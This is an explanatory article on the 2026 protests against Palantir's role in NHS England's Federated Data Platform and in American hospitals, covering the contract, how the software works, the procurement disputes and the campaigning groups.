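# Protests against Palantir in NHS and American hospitals, 2026

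## Palantir, hospitals and the protests of autumn 2026

On 30 September 2026 hundreds of nurses marched through San Francisco to demand that hospitals stop using software from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis systems to governments, armed forces and businesses. According to Gazetteer SF's *Nurses union takes to Market Street to demand ‘Palantir out!’* (2026), the march ended at the offices of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a Palantir customer that detains and deports immigrants. On 1 October campaigners across the United Kingdom gathered to oppose Palantir's £330 million contract to run the Federated Data Platform (FDP), which links hospital data for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. They met at 45 places, according to TechRadar's *Hands off our NHS data*.

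Both campaigns oppose Palantir and use much of the same language. But the contracts they oppose differ in who signed them, what the software does on the ward, whose records go into it and which law covers those records.

### What Palantir sells and who buys it

Palantir began in 2003 with counterterrorism software for American intelligence agencies and later began selling to businesses. According to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, it had 954 customers at the end of 2025 and revenue of $4.5 billion for the year. Governments supplied 54 per cent of that revenue, and American customers, including government ones, supplied 74 per cent. The twenty largest customers paid an average of $93.9 million each, together about two fifths of the total. Gerut (2026) reported in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* that in the third quarter of 2026 American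 commercial customers ($984 million) brought in more than American government ones ($953 million) for the first time.

Health care is a small part of Palantir's business. *Palantir in Healthcare* (2026), a factsheet by the American campaign groups Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee, estimates that it brought in 7 per cent of 2024 revenue, or about $194 million. (The main text mistakenly gives $194 million as the company's total revenue, but the endnote shows the calculation.) The estimate covers only commercial customers, so it probably leaves out the NHS. The NHS contract averages £47 million a year over seven years, which is under 1 per cent of the $8.53 billion that Palantir expects to take in 2026, so losing it would hardly affect the company's accounts. Palantir's British business as a whole is larger. In *Get Palantir out of our NHS* (2026), the MP Ribeiro-Addy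 counted 34 contracts across ten government departments, worth at least £900 million.

The company has four main products. Gotham is for armed forces and intelligence services. Apollo installs updates. The Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which dates from 2023, connects other companies' language models to a customer's data. Foundry, the product that matters most in hospitals, is a general system for combining and working with an organisation's data. All of Palantir's commercial customers now use Foundry.

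ICE's parent department also uses Foundry, according to the campaigners' factsheet, and many of the nurses' fears stem from this. Two organisations can both run Foundry without seeing each other's records, just as two firms can both use Excel. Data passes between them only when somebody who holds it sends it or has to hand it over. Knowing which software the agencies run is not enough to tell whether this has happened with health records, which would require evidence about particular transfers.

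### How Foundry works

Take a hospital with one system for admissions, another for beds and a third for operating theatres. Engineers connect Foundry to each of them and write pipelines, programs that fetch the data and clean it. The admissions system may hold a patient as a number and a ward code, while the bed system holds the same ward under another name. So the engineers map both to common objects with ordinary names, such as "patient" and "bed", and record the links between them: this patient is in that bed. (The two objects are an illustration; a real hospital's map would have many more.)

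Palantir calls this layer the Ontology. Besides data, it contains what the company calls logic and actions, so a bed can come with rules about who may go in it and a list of things staff may do, such as reserving it or marking it clean. Developers build applications on top, such as a ward screen, a theatre schedule or a list of patients who are ready to go home, and these all draw on the same objects. Access permissions carry over from the source data to analyses built on it, and the software logs what users do.

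NHS England, the national body that runs the English health service, describes the FDP in its *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* as a layer on top of existing systems, with hospitals' own patient record systems remaining the primary clinical record. A mistake in the admissions system will therefore also appear in Foundry unless a check catches it. The arrangement also explains much of the worry about vendor lock-in, a customer's inability to change supplier without high cost or disruption. NHS England owns the data model it commissioned for the FDP, while Palantir keeps the rights in Foundry. The NHS could therefore keep the data model if it changed supplier, but applications that run on Foundry, even those the NHS owns, might need rebuilding.

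### Three things that people call "AI"

Journalists use the term "AI" loosely in this dispute. *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* (Marsden, 2026) called the product behind the English platform Palantir's "flagship AI system", and *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) referred to a "hospital AI tool". Campaigners also use the term loosely, and the American factsheet groups bed placement, staff scheduling, letters to insurers and data analysis under "AI". At least three kinds of software are involved.

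Dashboards and rules are the simplest tools. A dashboard displays what the records already contain, and a rule applies an instruction that a person wrote in advance, such as flagging anyone who appears twice on a waiting list. From NHS England's descriptions, most of the English products appear to be of these kinds. OPTICA, for instance, gathers in one place the information that staff need to discharge a patient. NHS England mentions AI tools only as something the platform could support in future. Its descriptions are short, though, and "prioritising those with the most urgent needs" could mean a simple sort or a more complex method.

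Forecasting and optimisation go beyond the records. A forecast estimates how many patients will arrive tomorrow. An optimiser searches possible rotas or bed plans for the one that best meets a goal somebody has chosen, such as covering every shift at the lowest cost. American hospitals buy software for these jobs. The Cleveland Clinic uses Palantir to predict demand, manage bed assignments and allocate staff. HCA Healthcare, the country's largest for-profit hospital chain, schedules nurses at more than 80 hospitals with a tool called Timpani.

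Language-model tools read and write text. The factsheet lists a Palantir product for dealing with insurers that refuse to pay. Nebraska Medicine, a hospital system in Omaha, uses AIP and Foundry partly for that purpose. Because Palantir bundles AIP with Foundry, the name on the contract does not show which kind of software a given ward uses.

Jennifer Lloyd, a nurse from San Luis Obispo, told Gazetteer SF that Palantir's software often puts patients in infection rooms who do not need to be there, so that no bed is free when an infectious patient arrives. She was speaking of hospitals that use Palantir in general, and her account leaves open whether the cause is an out-of-date entry, a bad rule or an optimiser. A nurse's most useful objection depends on which it is. Somebody can correct an entry or rewrite a rule. But if an optimiser made the placement, every input may be right and the result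 still poor, because the goal gives too little weight to keeping isolation rooms free. The nurse then has to ask what the software maximises, how often it goes wrong and whether staff can overrule it.

Complaints about staffing mostly concern optimisation. National Nurses United (NNU), the largest American union of registered nurses, objected to executives using technology to decide "how many nurses are on a unit", in a press release quoted by UE, another American union. A more accurate forecast would not end that dispute, because it is about the goal and who makes the final decision. With a language model, the danger is a fluent letter that misstates a patient's condition, so it is sensible to demand that a person read the letter before it is sent. Palantir offers human review steps in AIP, but these only help if the hospital uses them.

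Patients can do less. In England they can ask to see the information an organisation holds about them, which helps with a wrong entry but hardly at all with a forecast. Refusing the use of their data is harder. In a parliamentary debate on 16 April 2026, an MP cited reports that patients' data opt-outs do not apply to the FDP (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

One objection is to Palantir's work for ICE, whatever software the hospital uses. A nurse who wants nothing to do with an ICE supplier will object to a dashboard as much as to a language model, and no technical improvement will resolve that objection.

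### One contract in England, many in the United States

NHS England signed a single contract, which funds the platform for up to 240 NHS organisations, and has published a version of the text. The official notice on Contracts Finder (2024), the government's public register of contracts, lists a value of £182.2 million and an end date of 15 February 2027. The better-known figure of £330 million is NHS England's figure for the full seven years. NHS trusts, the public bodies that run the hospitals, choose which of the platform's products to use, but they did not choose the supplier.

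This gives British campaigners and Parliament a single decision to target, which a small group of ministers can take. A committee of MPs recommended using the "break clause" of February 2027, the common name for the government's option not to extend the contract after its first three years. The legal campaign group Good Law Project excerpted the committee's report in *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS*.

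American hospitals have no such centre. Each company or public system signs its own contracts, often without publishing them. The campaigners assembled their factsheet largely from press releases, news reports and Palantir's promotional videos. They found at least four national hospital systems and four regional networks with Palantir contracts, together covering 46 states. HCA alone has 186 hospitals. Researchers uncovered the contract with New York City's public hospitals by filing a public records request, but private chains can generally ignore such requests.

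Many of the nurses who spoke to Gazetteer SF at the march were unsure whether their hospital used Palantir. The same uncertainty makes national figures hard to check. According to NNU's press release, Palantir manages more than a fifth of American hospital beds. The factsheet attributes the figure, 21 per cent, to company executives. Neither document defines "manages", so it is unclear whether the total includes beds in hospitals that use Foundry only for insurance letters.

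### One patient's record

Suppose an 81-year-old woman breaks her hip and goes into an English hospital. Her record contains her name, address, date of birth, fracture, ward, bed and operation date.

Under UK data protection law, a data controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a data processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The trust that runs the hospital is the controller for this record and has its own separate copy of the platform, called an "instance". According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, Palantir is a processor and may not market NHS data or train an AI model on it.

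Those terms specify who gives the instructions, but not who can see patient records, since a processor may handle data that still includes patients' names. NHS England's claim that it keeps control of the data is therefore compatible with Ribeiro-Addy's reply that Palantir has access to identifiable patient data. Establishing who can open a record requires evidence about accounts and permissions.

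Identifiable data is the record as the ward needs it, including the patient's name. De-identified data has had the name and other direct identifiers removed. NHS England says this happens before information leaves the trust for planning purposes, whether it goes to the national instance or to an integrated care board, the body that plans and pays for services in one area. One method replaces the woman's name with a code, which lets analysts follow her through several records without knowing who she is. Another adds her to a total, such as 14 hip fractures that week, and removes her individual record altogether. The total protects her better, because she may be the only patient of her age who had that operation at that hospital on that day, and someone could then identify her by comparing the coded record with another list.

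Contracts also differ on what a supplier may do with de-identified records. The American campaigners quote New York City's former agreement, which allowed Palantir to strip identifiers from patients' health information and use the result "for purposes other than research". The English contract bars Palantir from commercialising NHS data, even in anonymised form.

### Timeline, 2020 to December 2026

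- March 2020: NHS England begins using Foundry for its Covid-19 Data Store.
- 2021: Tampa General Hospital in Florida becomes one of Palantir's first health-care customers.
- January 2023: The Cleveland Clinic and Palantir announce their partnership, a ten-year deal.
- 20 June 2023: NHS England publishes a 12-month "transition" contract, by the date in NHS England's *Procurement*; Digital Health reported that it was worth £25 million to Palantir.
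- 21 November 2023: Palantir's consortium wins the FDP contract ahead of bidders including Oracle and IBM, according to Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023).
- March 2024: The FDP contract formally begins.
- 5 February 2026: Date of a planned vigil near Palantir's Palo Alto campus, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses, community allies to highlight connection between ICE violence and Palantir*.
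- March 2026: New York City's public hospital system announces that it is dropping Palantir.
- 16 April 2026: MPs debate the FDP in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber.
- 16 June 2026: MPs question the health minister Preet Kaur Gill and outside experts, in the hearing behind the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).
- July 2026: News emerges of the same committee's letter urging Gill to leave the contract at the February 2027 break, in Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026).
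- 27 August 2026: Nurses stop traffic in eight American cities, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’* (2026).
- 30 September 2026: Nurses march in San Francisco.
- 1 October 2026: Campaigners hold their day of action across the United Kingdom.
- 16 November 2026: The health minister James Frith announces that the FDP contract will run to March 2029; Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reported that a new tender will start in late 2027.
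- December 2026: The contract is still in its first term, with the transition process due to begin in January, according to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026).

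## The NHS Federated Data Platform and its contract

To book a knee replacement, a hospital scheduler has to know whether the patient still wants the operation and is fit for it, which theatre has a free session, and whether a bed will be available afterwards. These facts are often in separate computer systems, so the scheduler checks each system or uses a spreadsheet that a colleague compiled earlier. If the patient has since cancelled and nobody has updated the spreadsheet, the theatre may stand empty while other people wait. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, uses a similar example to explain the FDP's purpose.

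Some hospitals had solved this problem before the FDP existed. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told the Health and Social Care Committee in June 2026 that after an earlier national IT programme failed, the NHS put its money into selected trusts. Those trusts moved ahead while others kept struggling with basic systems. Hospitals' systems also differ, so a planner comparing two trusts may first have to convert one trust's records into the other's format.

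### From hospital systems to a single screen

Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, called the FDP an "overlay" on the NHS's separate stores of data at the June hearing. The word can mislead, because the platform holds copies of data. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told MPs in July 2025 that all the NHS data on the platform sits in the London region of Amazon's cloud service, according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee* (2025). Martin Wrigley, an MP who used to install systems of this type, said the method is to analyse extracts of data so that the analysis does not disturb hospitals' day-to-day systems. The design avoids a single national database holding everyone's records.

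Each trust and each integrated care board (ICB) has its own instance and decides who may use it. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer of NHS Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault in which each organisation's instance is a safety deposit box. A trust can build things with the vault's tools and bring in some of its own. If it moves to another bank, it has to leave some of the vault's tools behind, perhaps including ones it used without fully understanding them.

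NHS England runs a further instance, used for national planning, that replaces several older systems, according to NHS England's *federated data platform*. Local data is de-identified on its way to this instance, and MPs dispute how well the arrangements for doing so protect patients. NHS England also uses the platform to run vaccination programmes, including those for Covid-19, flu and meningitis B.

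Separate instances are only comparable if they describe things in the same way. Shadbolt gave the example of dates. One system may record 3 April 2026 as 03/04/26 and another as 2026-04-03, and an American reader would take the first for 4 March. The NHS's "canonical data model" is a common set of definitions for dates, patients, beds, operating theatres and much else. In *NHS*, a minister's written answer to an MP, Smyth (2025) described it as an open schema that everyone connecting to the FDP must use, and said that NHS England had taken steps to publish it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Hennessy, who criticised other parts of the programme, applauded the model as a critical step.

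The data model only specifies what a bed is and how it relates to a patient, whereas Palantir's Ontology holds the data on actual beds and patients. People use the two terms interchangeably. Mosley spoke of a "homogeneous ontology, or what the NHS calls a canonical data model", and NHS England also describes its model as an ontology.

The difference matters if the NHS changes supplier. Shadbolt said there was nothing unique about a list of medical terms and the relations between them, and that alternatives existed. He was concerned that NHS experts had supplied the knowledge while Palantir's engineers had mapped it into the company's format, which could make the two hard to separate. He advised MPs to seek a warranty that the NHS's model contains none of Palantir's intellectual property.

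### The applications

Staff mostly use the platform through applications built on it. The table lists the main ones for patient care, with figures for the end of March 2026 from NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits*.

| Application | What staff use it for | Trusts reporting benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient Care Co-ordination Solution, theatres module | Finding under-used theatre sessions and booking operations | 39 |
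| Inpatient Care Co-ordination Solution, waiting-list module | Checking whether people waiting for admission still need it | 37 |
| Referral to Treatment validation tool | Checking the records of people referred for non-urgent care | 27 |
| OPTICA | Tracking patients towards discharge | 25 |
| Outpatient Care Co-ordination Solution | Finding duplicate and outdated entries on outpatient lists | 16 |
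| Cancer 360 | Following people with known or suspected cancer through tests and treatment | 2 (5 use it) |

The waiting-list module would compare the knee patient's entry with criteria that the NHS has agreed and flag any apparent problem, such as a second entry under the same name. Staff would then decide whether to remove the entry. The theatres module would show the scheduler a session with room for her. After the operation, OPTICA would combine the hospital's record with information from social care, so that a nurse could see that she was fit to leave but still waiting for help at home. Cancer 360 does a similar job over a longer period, using data from cancer registers, test bookings and results, and treatment systems.

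Trusts can choose among these tools. Mosley told MPs that a hospital with a better application of its own could keep it, and that the push for uniformity applied to the underlying data. Other companies can offer applications through a marketplace called the Solution Exchange, but Shadbolt doubted that it yet gave rivals a real chance to compete with products such as the cancer tool.

### Where the platform uses AI

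Most of these applications seem to need no AI. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, for example, tested a waiting-list tool that looks for letters containing "discharge" or "discharged", according to Digital Health's *Chelsea and Westminster pilots clinical letters tool on FDP*. On that description, the tool is little more than a word search. It might also pick out a letter explaining why a patient could not yet be discharged, so somebody still has to read the letters it finds.

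In a written answer on 18 August 2026, a minister confirmed that the FDP contains Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (Department of Health and Social Care, *NHS*, 2026). The minister said it could be used to improve workflows, reduce administration, help develop data pipelines and summarise information.

The clearest case is a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a GP what happened in hospital. A large language model picks out details such as diagnoses and test results from the patient's record. Chelsea and Westminster developed the tool and has used it since August 2025, according to Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). By spring 2026 a second London trust was also using it, and EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* described it as a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class. NHS England plans to offer it nationally.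 Before it does, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs want more evidence that the tool is safe and properly regulated. Their caution seems reasonable, since a GP who did not see the patient in hospital may not notice that a letter has left out a change of medicine.

The rules for AI on the platform apply to every supplier. According to *Palantir* (2026), another written answer from the Department of Health and Social Care, they include data protection law, with a written assessment of the risks to people's data, the government's AI Playbook, and a transparency standard for algorithms. All models must run through connections based in the United Kingdom. These rules deal mainly with privacy, openness and responsibility. The accuracy of a discharge letter depends more on clinical safety checks, which the August answer also requires, and on the doctor who signs it.

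### From a £1 trial to a national tender

Palantir's work with the NHS began with the pandemic. According to Mosley, Downing Street invited nearly every technology company with a British presence to a meeting in February 2020 and read out a list of needs, including bringing data together. Palantir offered its software free for what was effectively a three-month trial. Mosley said the company charged £1 only because the NHS's payment system required a price.

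NHS England used Foundry for its Covid-19 Data Store, which helped it plan supplies of protective equipment and, later, vaccinations. In July 2020 Palantir won a new contract worth an estimated £1 million, according to Digital Health's *Palantir's road to the Federated Data Platform contract* (2023), and extensions followed. In 2021 the news site openDemocracy, supported by the legal campaign group Foxglove, challenged Palantir's continuing work in court. The case ended after the government agreed to consult the public before extending that work beyond the pandemic.

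The permanent platform first appeared in a tender notice in April 2022. Digital Health's *Next update on Federated Data Platform expected in autumn* (2022) reported that the planned value had risen from £240 million to £360 million by July. NHS England wanted the platform for five purposes: reducing the backlog of planned care, vaccination, studying the health needs of whole populations, co-ordinating care and managing supplies.

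While the tender was in preparation, NHS England was already testing two of the future applications, OPTICA and a tool for planned operations, on its existing Foundry platform. *Federated Data Platform Programme* (Dunn, 2024), the health department's formal assessment of the project, stated that the new platform would take over Foundry's existing functions, including vaccinations and stocks of protective equipment. It added that the NHS could not go on expanding the two pilots without a new contract. Palantir therefore entered the competition as the supplier of the system that the winner would have to replace.

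NHS England says that several assessors judged the bids on criteria including finances, technical capability, data security, information governance and social value. They chose Palantir's consortium in November 2023. Its other members were the consultancies Accenture and PwC, the health-care consultancy Carnall Farrar, and NECS, an NHS support organisation from the north of England. Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister responsible, told MPs that three of the four partners were British companies and the fourth was from Northern Ireland. She may have meant Accenture, which has its headquarters in Dublin.

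### Complaints about the competition

One complaint is that offers like the £1 trial discriminate against small firms that cannot afford to work for nothing. The chair of the Commons science committee put this to Mosley, who compared the trial to a magazine subscription in which the first few issues are free and said that government guidance recommends trying technology before buying it. The emergency is a good reason for what happened in March 2020, but a weaker one for the following three years, in which Palantir could learn how the NHS used its data while possible rivals could not. Shadbolt expects the same problem at the next tender, because the current supplier will know so much about how hospitals work. A tender can be lawful and "open to any eligible supplier" and still favour a company with this kind of advantage.

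Critics also doubt that the government looked hard enough for an alternative. Ben Coleman, a Labour MP, asked the June hearing of the Health and Social Care Committee whether the NHS could have built the platform itself. Gill answered that officials had searched the market before the tender and that British companies with the capability "simply did not exist". This did not address the NHS's own capacity to build it. Earlier in the same hearing, Hennessy had said that Greater Manchester's technology could match anything the FDP did for an ICB, although he distinguished this from the daily running of a hospital. He thought it would be easy to assemble a British system from components, though not necessarily from one company. Gill may therefore have been right that no single British firm could supply the whole package, but that result depended partly on the decision to buy a package.

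Coleman's most serious questions were about personal connections, and he based them on reports in the *Financial Times*. He said that Samantha Jones, now the health department's most senior civil servant, was an adviser to Carnall Farrar at the time of the procurement. According to Coleman, she also helped Global Counsel, Peter Mandelson's lobbying firm, to organise a round table on the government's ten-year health plan in 2026. Palantir had been one of the firm's clients. (Mandelson is a former Labour cabinet minister.)

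Gill replied that officials and politicians must declare conflicts of interest, and that as she understood it, none of the people in the reports had taken part in the decision to award the contract. Coleman offered no evidence that they had. The round table is more relevant to the decision on extending the contract, because by Coleman's dating it took place more than two years after the award and cannot have influenced it. When Coleman asked whether anyone should stand aside from the extension decision, Gill spoke about the NHS's control of its data and did not answer him directly.

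Coleman also said that Palantir had "lowballed" to win. Testing this claim would require the rival bids and an estimate of Palantir's actual costs.

### What the contract commits each side to

The contract allows NHS England to spend up to £330 million over seven years but does not commit it to spending that amount. NHS England's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* also describes the £182.2 million in the official notice as "not a committed amount", because NHS England pays for the platform as it uses it. When the contract was awarded, the health technology news site HTN reported that spending was expected to be at least £25.6 million in the first year.

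Sources disagree on when the first term ends. NHS England's contract explainer states that the contract formally began in March 2024 and that its first three years run to March 2027. This is the better date because it follows from the formal start, and Powell's briefing for MPs also uses it. Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) and several campaigners put the break clause in February, which fits the end date in the government's contracts register.

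After the first term, NHS England can extend the contract by two years, then by one, and then by one more, so it could end in March 2029, 2030 or 2031. Ministers decide whether to extend it, and they have now used the two-year option.

"Break clause" is a loose name for this arrangement. A true break clause lets a customer leave a contract that would otherwise continue, whereas NHS England had committed to only three years. Coleman argued that the contract would end unless ministers chose to extend it, and Gill agreed. But Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England director in charge of the FDP, said the NHS had to give Palantir 90 days' notice, by December 2026, if it was not going to extend. Hennessy thought this notice requirement was part of the reason people talked of a break. The hearing did not settle what would have happened if ministers had neither extended the contract nor given notice.

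NHS England owns the data model and Palantir owns Foundry, but people tend to lump several other things together with these as "the platform":

- **The data.** Palantir has no intellectual property rights in NHS data.
- **NHS-built applications.** NHS England owns the products that it commissions, including those that NHS staff build.
- **The code that customers write.** Mosley told MPs that the logic customers create in Foundry belongs to them, and that they write it in open languages such as Python and can export it.
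- **Connections to other systems.** Mosley accepted that a departing customer would need a substitute for the ones that Foundry provides.
- **Know-how.** Wrigley, who had studied the contract, said that it assigned know-how entirely to Palantir, and that he had never seen another contract that mentioned it.

Mosley called the technical risk of lock-in "extremely low" and cited a Cabinet Office border project that had exported its work from Foundry and closed its instance. But that project was ending because the need for it had faded, so it is weak evidence of how easily the NHS could move a system that hospitals use every day. The contract also has terms on handing over to another supplier, including a period of assistance that campaigners say could last up to 24 months.

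In an extreme event during the contract, NHS England can take control of the service and limit access to the data. Every year the supplier must test how it would recover from an outage. It must also keep personal data out of reach of its staff and contractors abroad.

### How many organisations use it

NHS England reported that, by the end of May 2026, 170 NHS trusts had signed up to the FDP, 139 were live on it and 137 reported benefits. England had 205 trusts providing hospital, community and mental health care, according to *NHS Trusts* (Merron, 2026), a minister's answer in the House of Lords. So about 83 per cent had signed up and 68 per cent were live.

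A trust signs up through a memorandum of understanding, which is weak evidence that it wants the platform. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, told MPs that the number of trusts joining showed demand for the FDP. Wrigley countered that trusts had no option. National planning guidance issued in October 2025 had stated that trusts "should" sign. Bhayat said that this was not a mandate and that NHS England had since made clear that trusts with better tools could keep them.

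The programme also had a target of 85 per cent by March 2026, and whether it met that target depends on which trusts are counted. Merron gave the target as 85 per cent of all NHS trusts. Bhayat told the June hearing that it covered only the 134 acute trusts, which treat physical illness in hospital, and that 117 of them (87 per cent) were using the platform by the end of March. Two months later, the share of all 205 trusts using it was still well under 85 per cent. Bhayat added that the contract set a lower target of 100 trusts by the end of the second year, which the programme had passed.

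Nearly all ICBs have signed up to the platform. The figure was 41 of 42 in late 2025, according to Ahmed (2025), in *NHS*, and 35 of 36 by June 2026. The number fell because boards merged. The one board that has not signed up is presumably Greater Manchester, which uses its own system although its hospitals use the FDP.

Whether a trust is live is a poor measure of how much it uses the platform. At the end of March, 39 trusts reported benefits from the most widely used application in the table, about a third of the number that Bhayat counted as users at that date. Part of the gap arises because NHS England also counts tools for analysing data and submitting returns, so a trust can report benefits even if no ward or theatre uses the FDP.

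In November 2026 *The Guardian* found that 29 trusts on NHS England's list of those benefiting from the platform said they did not use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting*). If all 29 are right, the total of 137 falls to about 108, or roughly half of England's trusts. Some of the disagreement may be over what counts as use, since an analyst could send a return through the FDP at a trust whose managers would say they do not use it.

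## The British campaign and its day of action on 1 October 2026

The British campaign put pressure on trusts, which can decline to use the FDP, and on ministers, who could have declined to extend its contract. On 1 October 2026 its supporters gathered in more than 30 cities, often outside hospitals. TechRadar reported that the largest protest drew hundreds of people to Palantir's London office. In Bristol, about 50 people stood outside the Royal Infirmary as outpatients arrived and passing drivers sounded their horns.

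More than 100 people protested at St Thomas' Hospital in London, according to *NHS England must end its £330 million Palantir contract* (2026), an article in the Workers Revolutionary Party's newspaper. *Healthcare workers across London protest Palantir in the NHS* (Stein, 2026) describes protests at two more London hospitals. Save Lewisham Hospital and Keep Our NHS Public organised the Lewisham protest, and Green councillors joined it. At the Royal London, campaigners from Barts Health NHS Trust protested with other workers and with patients from across east London. Barts has used the theatre-scheduling application since late 2023.

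Some protests were tiny. In Truro, about ten people handed leaflets to patients and staff outside the health centre (Mumrick, 2026, *Activists take on NHS in hopes to end Palantir Contract*). They did not choose the location in response to anything the local trusts had done. There seems to be no national head count. A rough guess is that 1,000 to 2,500 people took part, assuming most of the other protests were between Truro's and Bristol's in size.

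According to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026), 44,000 people had filed formal objections to the platform under data protection law by the eve of the protests, and NHS England said it would respond.

The MP Jeremy Corbyn attended a demonstration at the Whittington Hospital in north London. *Protesters demand ‘No Palantir in our NHS’ as Amnesty steps up campaign* (Pickard-Whitehead, 2026) dates it to 8 October. That date is probably a mistake, because the article also gives it for Amnesty's whole day of action, which other reports place on 1 October.

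### What the protesters asked for

Campaigners wanted ministers to use the break clause, and they wanted trusts and ICBs to stop using the platform or not adopt it. At the Royal London, they also asked Barts to pass the public's concerns on to NHS England. In Sheffield, organisers planned a hospital protest followed by an evening of writing letters to MPs (No Palantir In NHS S Yorkshire, 2026).

A trust may find it awkward to refuse the FDP even if NHS England does not require it. Homerton Hospital in east London said it "needs to engage" with the FDP because other trusts already use it and because, unlike other software, it is free to NHS bodies. Hackney Citizen's *Campaigners urge Hackney NHS Trust to reject ‘shocking’ data sharing program* also quoted the hospital as saying that it would have to consider the platform if NHS England judged its performance by use of the FDP. WIRED's *‘Hands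 Off Our NHS’* (2026) quoted NHS England's Ayub Bhayat as saying that there is "no requirement for its use".

### The organisations

The campaign No Palantir in the NHS formed after the company won the contract in November 2023. Corporate Watch, a research group that has investigated the platform with the campaign, describes the campaign as a network of NHS workers, patients and community groups. The BMJ reported that a coalition of health, patient and human rights organisations and unions emailed NHS trusts in March 2026, asking them to ignore NHS England's instruction to sign up to the platform.

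Medact, an organisation of health workers, has written much of the case that campaigners put to local NHS bodies. Its *Palantir Briefing March 2026* is for trust boards, integrated care boards and health scrutiny committees. It covers the human rights allegations against Palantir, the company's government contracts and the risks to a trust that adopts its software. Medact members also protested at a closed meeting that Palantir hosted for NHS leaders, according to Medact's *Health workers confront NHS leaders at closed-door Palantir meeting*.

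Amnesty International UK endorsed that briefing and has become the campaign's best-known backer. It asks supporters to sign a letter to the health secretary, Yvette Cooper. Amnesty in Salisbury & South Wiltshire's *Palantir demonstration* (2026) records that members of one of its local groups travelled to the protest in Southampton. Keep Our NHS Public also works through local groups.

Foxglove, which supported the 2021 court case over Palantir's pandemic work, concentrates on official claims. In June 2026 it wrote to the then health secretary, James Murray, to challenge NHS England's figures on the platform's benefits. Good Law Project and the patients' group Just Treatment run an online tool, *Say no to Palantir in the NHS*, which shows people whether their local trust uses the software and helps them email it. Stein reported that more than 2,000 east London residents had demanded an end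 to Palantir's role by May 2026, and linked the figure to this tool. EveryDoctor, a group led by doctors, publishes explanations for the public. Its *Palantir and the NHS* reports that people ask the group about Palantir more than about anything else in the health service.

On 12 November health workers and campaigners took a petition with more than 200,000 signatures to Downing Street, according to *Health workers petition PM to kick Palantir out of the NHS!* (2026), another article in the Workers Revolutionary Party's newspaper. Waddell's *Sold on data*, a student policy report that cites *The Guardian*, gives the same figure but refers to "petitions", so the total may combine several.

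Several petitions were in circulation. 38 Degrees' *Stop Palantir taking over our public services!* asks the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to scrap every public contract with the company. Global Justice Now's *No Palantir in Our NHS* had 21,712 signatures by 10 November. A petition in the name of NHS staff on Organise, a workplace campaign site, reached 33,453. Some people presumably signed more than one. The Organise petition also warns of increased workplace surveillance, a concern closer to the American nurses' complaints than to most British campaigners' arguments.

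### Doctors, nurses and other health workers

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union and professional body, has moved from lobbying against Palantir to advising doctors to limit their use of its software. At its annual meeting in June 2025, representatives voted to press for an end to all of Palantir's NHS contracts. They also called for a public audit of how well the software works, and for guidance on doctors' rights to refuse products from companies associated with warfare and human rights violations. BMA's *ARM 2025* (2025) records that they rejected one part of the motion, which called for a detailed BMA report on Palantir's human rights violations. The union's official response to the vote was milder than the motion, asking the NHS to review whether Palantir was still an appropriate provider.

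By February 2026 Tom Dolphin, chair of the BMA's council, wanted "a complete break" and no further contracts (Green, 2026, *Palantir and NHS*). He cited reports that ICE had used Palantir software to link medical records with other data. Digital Health's *BMA calls for NHS doctors to reject using the FDP* reports that he asked doctors to explore refusing any use of the FDP outside direct care, and to leave it entirely once a suitable alternative exists. A doctor could follow this advice and still use the FDP to arrange a patient's discharge. Refusals would mainly affect planning and analysis, where they are less likely to harm the patient being treated.

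In July the BMA also wrote to every ICB to ask which GP records were going into the platform. If it found improper use, it would support GPs in reminding patients of their right to opt out, according to Pulse's *BMA to urge GPs to promote data opt-outs if patient data used*.

UNISON, which represents many NHS staff other than doctors, opposes the contract outright. Before the November decision, its general secretary, Andrea Egan, said any extension would be "a betrayal of staff and patients". The union also backed an open letter from 117 NHS data and digital staff, which NHS Analysts Together published in *Over 100 digital data and tech staff*. The signatories are a tiny share of the workforce, but they work with NHS data, so it is harder to dismiss them as not understanding the software.

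The Royal College of Nursing (RCN), a nurses' union and professional body, appears to have taken no public position on Palantir. When the government announced new technology funding, the RCN's *Patient safety must be at heart of NHS technology upgrade* (2026) asked for basic equipment first, since some community nurses still had no mobile phone. *Protect Our Patients from Palantir* (2026), an open letter of 7 November to the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, praised the RCN for a recent "landmark" decision to challenge commercial interests, but did not say that the decision concerned Palantir. In the United States, by contrast, a nurses' union leads the campaign, and its members marched through San Francisco the day before the British protests.

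### The argument from Palantir's other customers

Many of the campaign's complaints are about access to patient records. Its ethical argument would survive even if the records were perfectly safe. It goes roughly like this:

1. Palantir supplies ICE and the Israeli military, which use its software in work that violates human rights.
2. A public health service should not pay a company that does such work.
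3. Patients distrust such a company and will withhold information that the NHS needs.

The claim about payment is a moral one and doesn't depend on evidence about patients' behaviour. The claim about distrust does need such evidence, but it could give a minister a reason to change supplier even if they see nothing wrong with Palantir's other work.

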